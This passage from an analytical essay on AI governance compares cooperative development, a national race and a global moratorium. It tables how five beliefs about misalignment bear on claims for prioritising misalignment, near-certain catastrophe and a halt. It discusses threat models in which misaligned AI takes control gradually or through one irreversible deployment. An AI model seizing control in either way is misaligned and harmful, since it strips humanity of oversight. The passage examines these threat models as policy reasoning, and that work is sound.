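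The priority claim can therefore hold without the belief in institutional failure. The near-certainty claim doesn't need that belief either, because it already assumes that somebody builds superintelligence soon and with current methods. Doubt about ordinary regulation does support the halt claim, although a halt would also need working institutions.

### How the beliefs decide the remedy

In 2024, Martin, Justin Bullock and Corin Katzke compared three broad strategies for governing AI. They asked which would look best depending on how hard alignment is and when AI could do any job that a person can do remotely.

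| Strategy | What it involves | When it looks best | Changing course later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative development | National and international rules give trustworthy developers the lead, and defensive AI spreads widely | Alignment is fairly easy, or there is plenty of time | Fairly easy, since governments can tighten the rules |
| Strategic advantage | The United States, perhaps with allies, takes over AI development and races for a dominant lead | Alignment is easy or moderately hard, and there are only a few years left | Hard, because racing undermines cooperation |
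| Global moratorium | Countries jointly stop or slow work above some level of capability | Alignment is very hard and time is short | Possible, though progress could be abrupt once people run new methods on better chips |

All three are meant to guard against misaligned AI as well as misuse and war between great powers, so a person worried mainly about misalignment could choose any of them. If alignment is very hard, a race becomes suicidal, since it doesn't matter who builds a system that nobody can control. If alignment is easy, a national lead may protect people from misuse, though it also concentrates power. If there are more than about twenty years to prepare, the comparison favours cooperation however hard alignment is.

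The comparison assumes that all three strategies are feasible, but treats a moratorium as the hardest to bring about. Its map also treats 2027 as an extremely early date for powerful AI, one at which a moratorium might be worthwhile even if alignment were fairly easy, because of misuse and instability. Forecasts as short as Christiano's in late 2026 now strengthen the case for a moratorium, although a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive isn't one of the five beliefs.

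The beliefs also affect the details of a remedy. Yudkowsky and Soares want international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024, which Harms values at over $200,000. Collier traces this proposal to the belief that a single superintelligence can't be countered by other systems and can improve its own code so much that it hardly needs hardware, which would make even a small cluster of chips dangerous. If dangerous AI will instead need an enormous data centre for years to come, governments could set the threshold much higher and monitor far fewer people. Collier feared that the proposed rules would wreck the world economy. Harms replied that people could keep using existing AI tools and would mainly give up new ones, which is a real but smaller loss.

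### Five beliefs and three conclusions

In the table, "needed" means the conclusion fails without the belief, "helpful" means the belief makes the conclusion more plausible, and "not needed" means the conclusion can hold without the belief and gains little support from it. Two of the beliefs come in several strengths, so the version that counts is given in the reasons.

| Belief | Priority claim | Near-certainty claim | Halt claim |
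|---|---|---|---|
| Fast or discontinuous takeoff | **Not needed.** Misaligned AI could also take control gradually, and speed makes human power grabs easier too. | **Helpful.** It leaves less time to replace current methods and learn from near-human AI. | **Helpful.** It rules out remedies that take years, but MIRI would want a halt anyway. |
| Capabilities generalize sharply and alignment does not | **Helpful.** It makes misalignment more likely and AI less useful to a would-be dictator. | **Helpful.** It is one way for alignment to fail, but training on the wrong goal is another. | **Helpful.** It makes tests on weaker systems less reassuring. |
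| Current methods will not be enough | **Helpful.** A substantial chance that they fail is sufficient. | **Needed.** If they had a fair chance of working, catastrophe would not be close to certain. | **Needed.** People must also doubt that better methods will arrive in time without a halt. |
| One decisive deployment | **Not needed.** People could lose control permanently without any single decisive moment. | **Needed**, but only as the claim that some failures can't be undone. A single winner isn't required. | **Needed** in the same mild form. If people could undo every failure, they could correct AI as they went along. |
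| Institutions will not respond in time | **Not needed.** It makes all three risks worse, and good regulation still requires work on misalignment. | **Not needed.** The claim already assumes that somebody builds superintelligence soon with current methods. | **Helpful** when the doubt is about weaker measures. Doubt about all institutions makes a halt unlikely too. |
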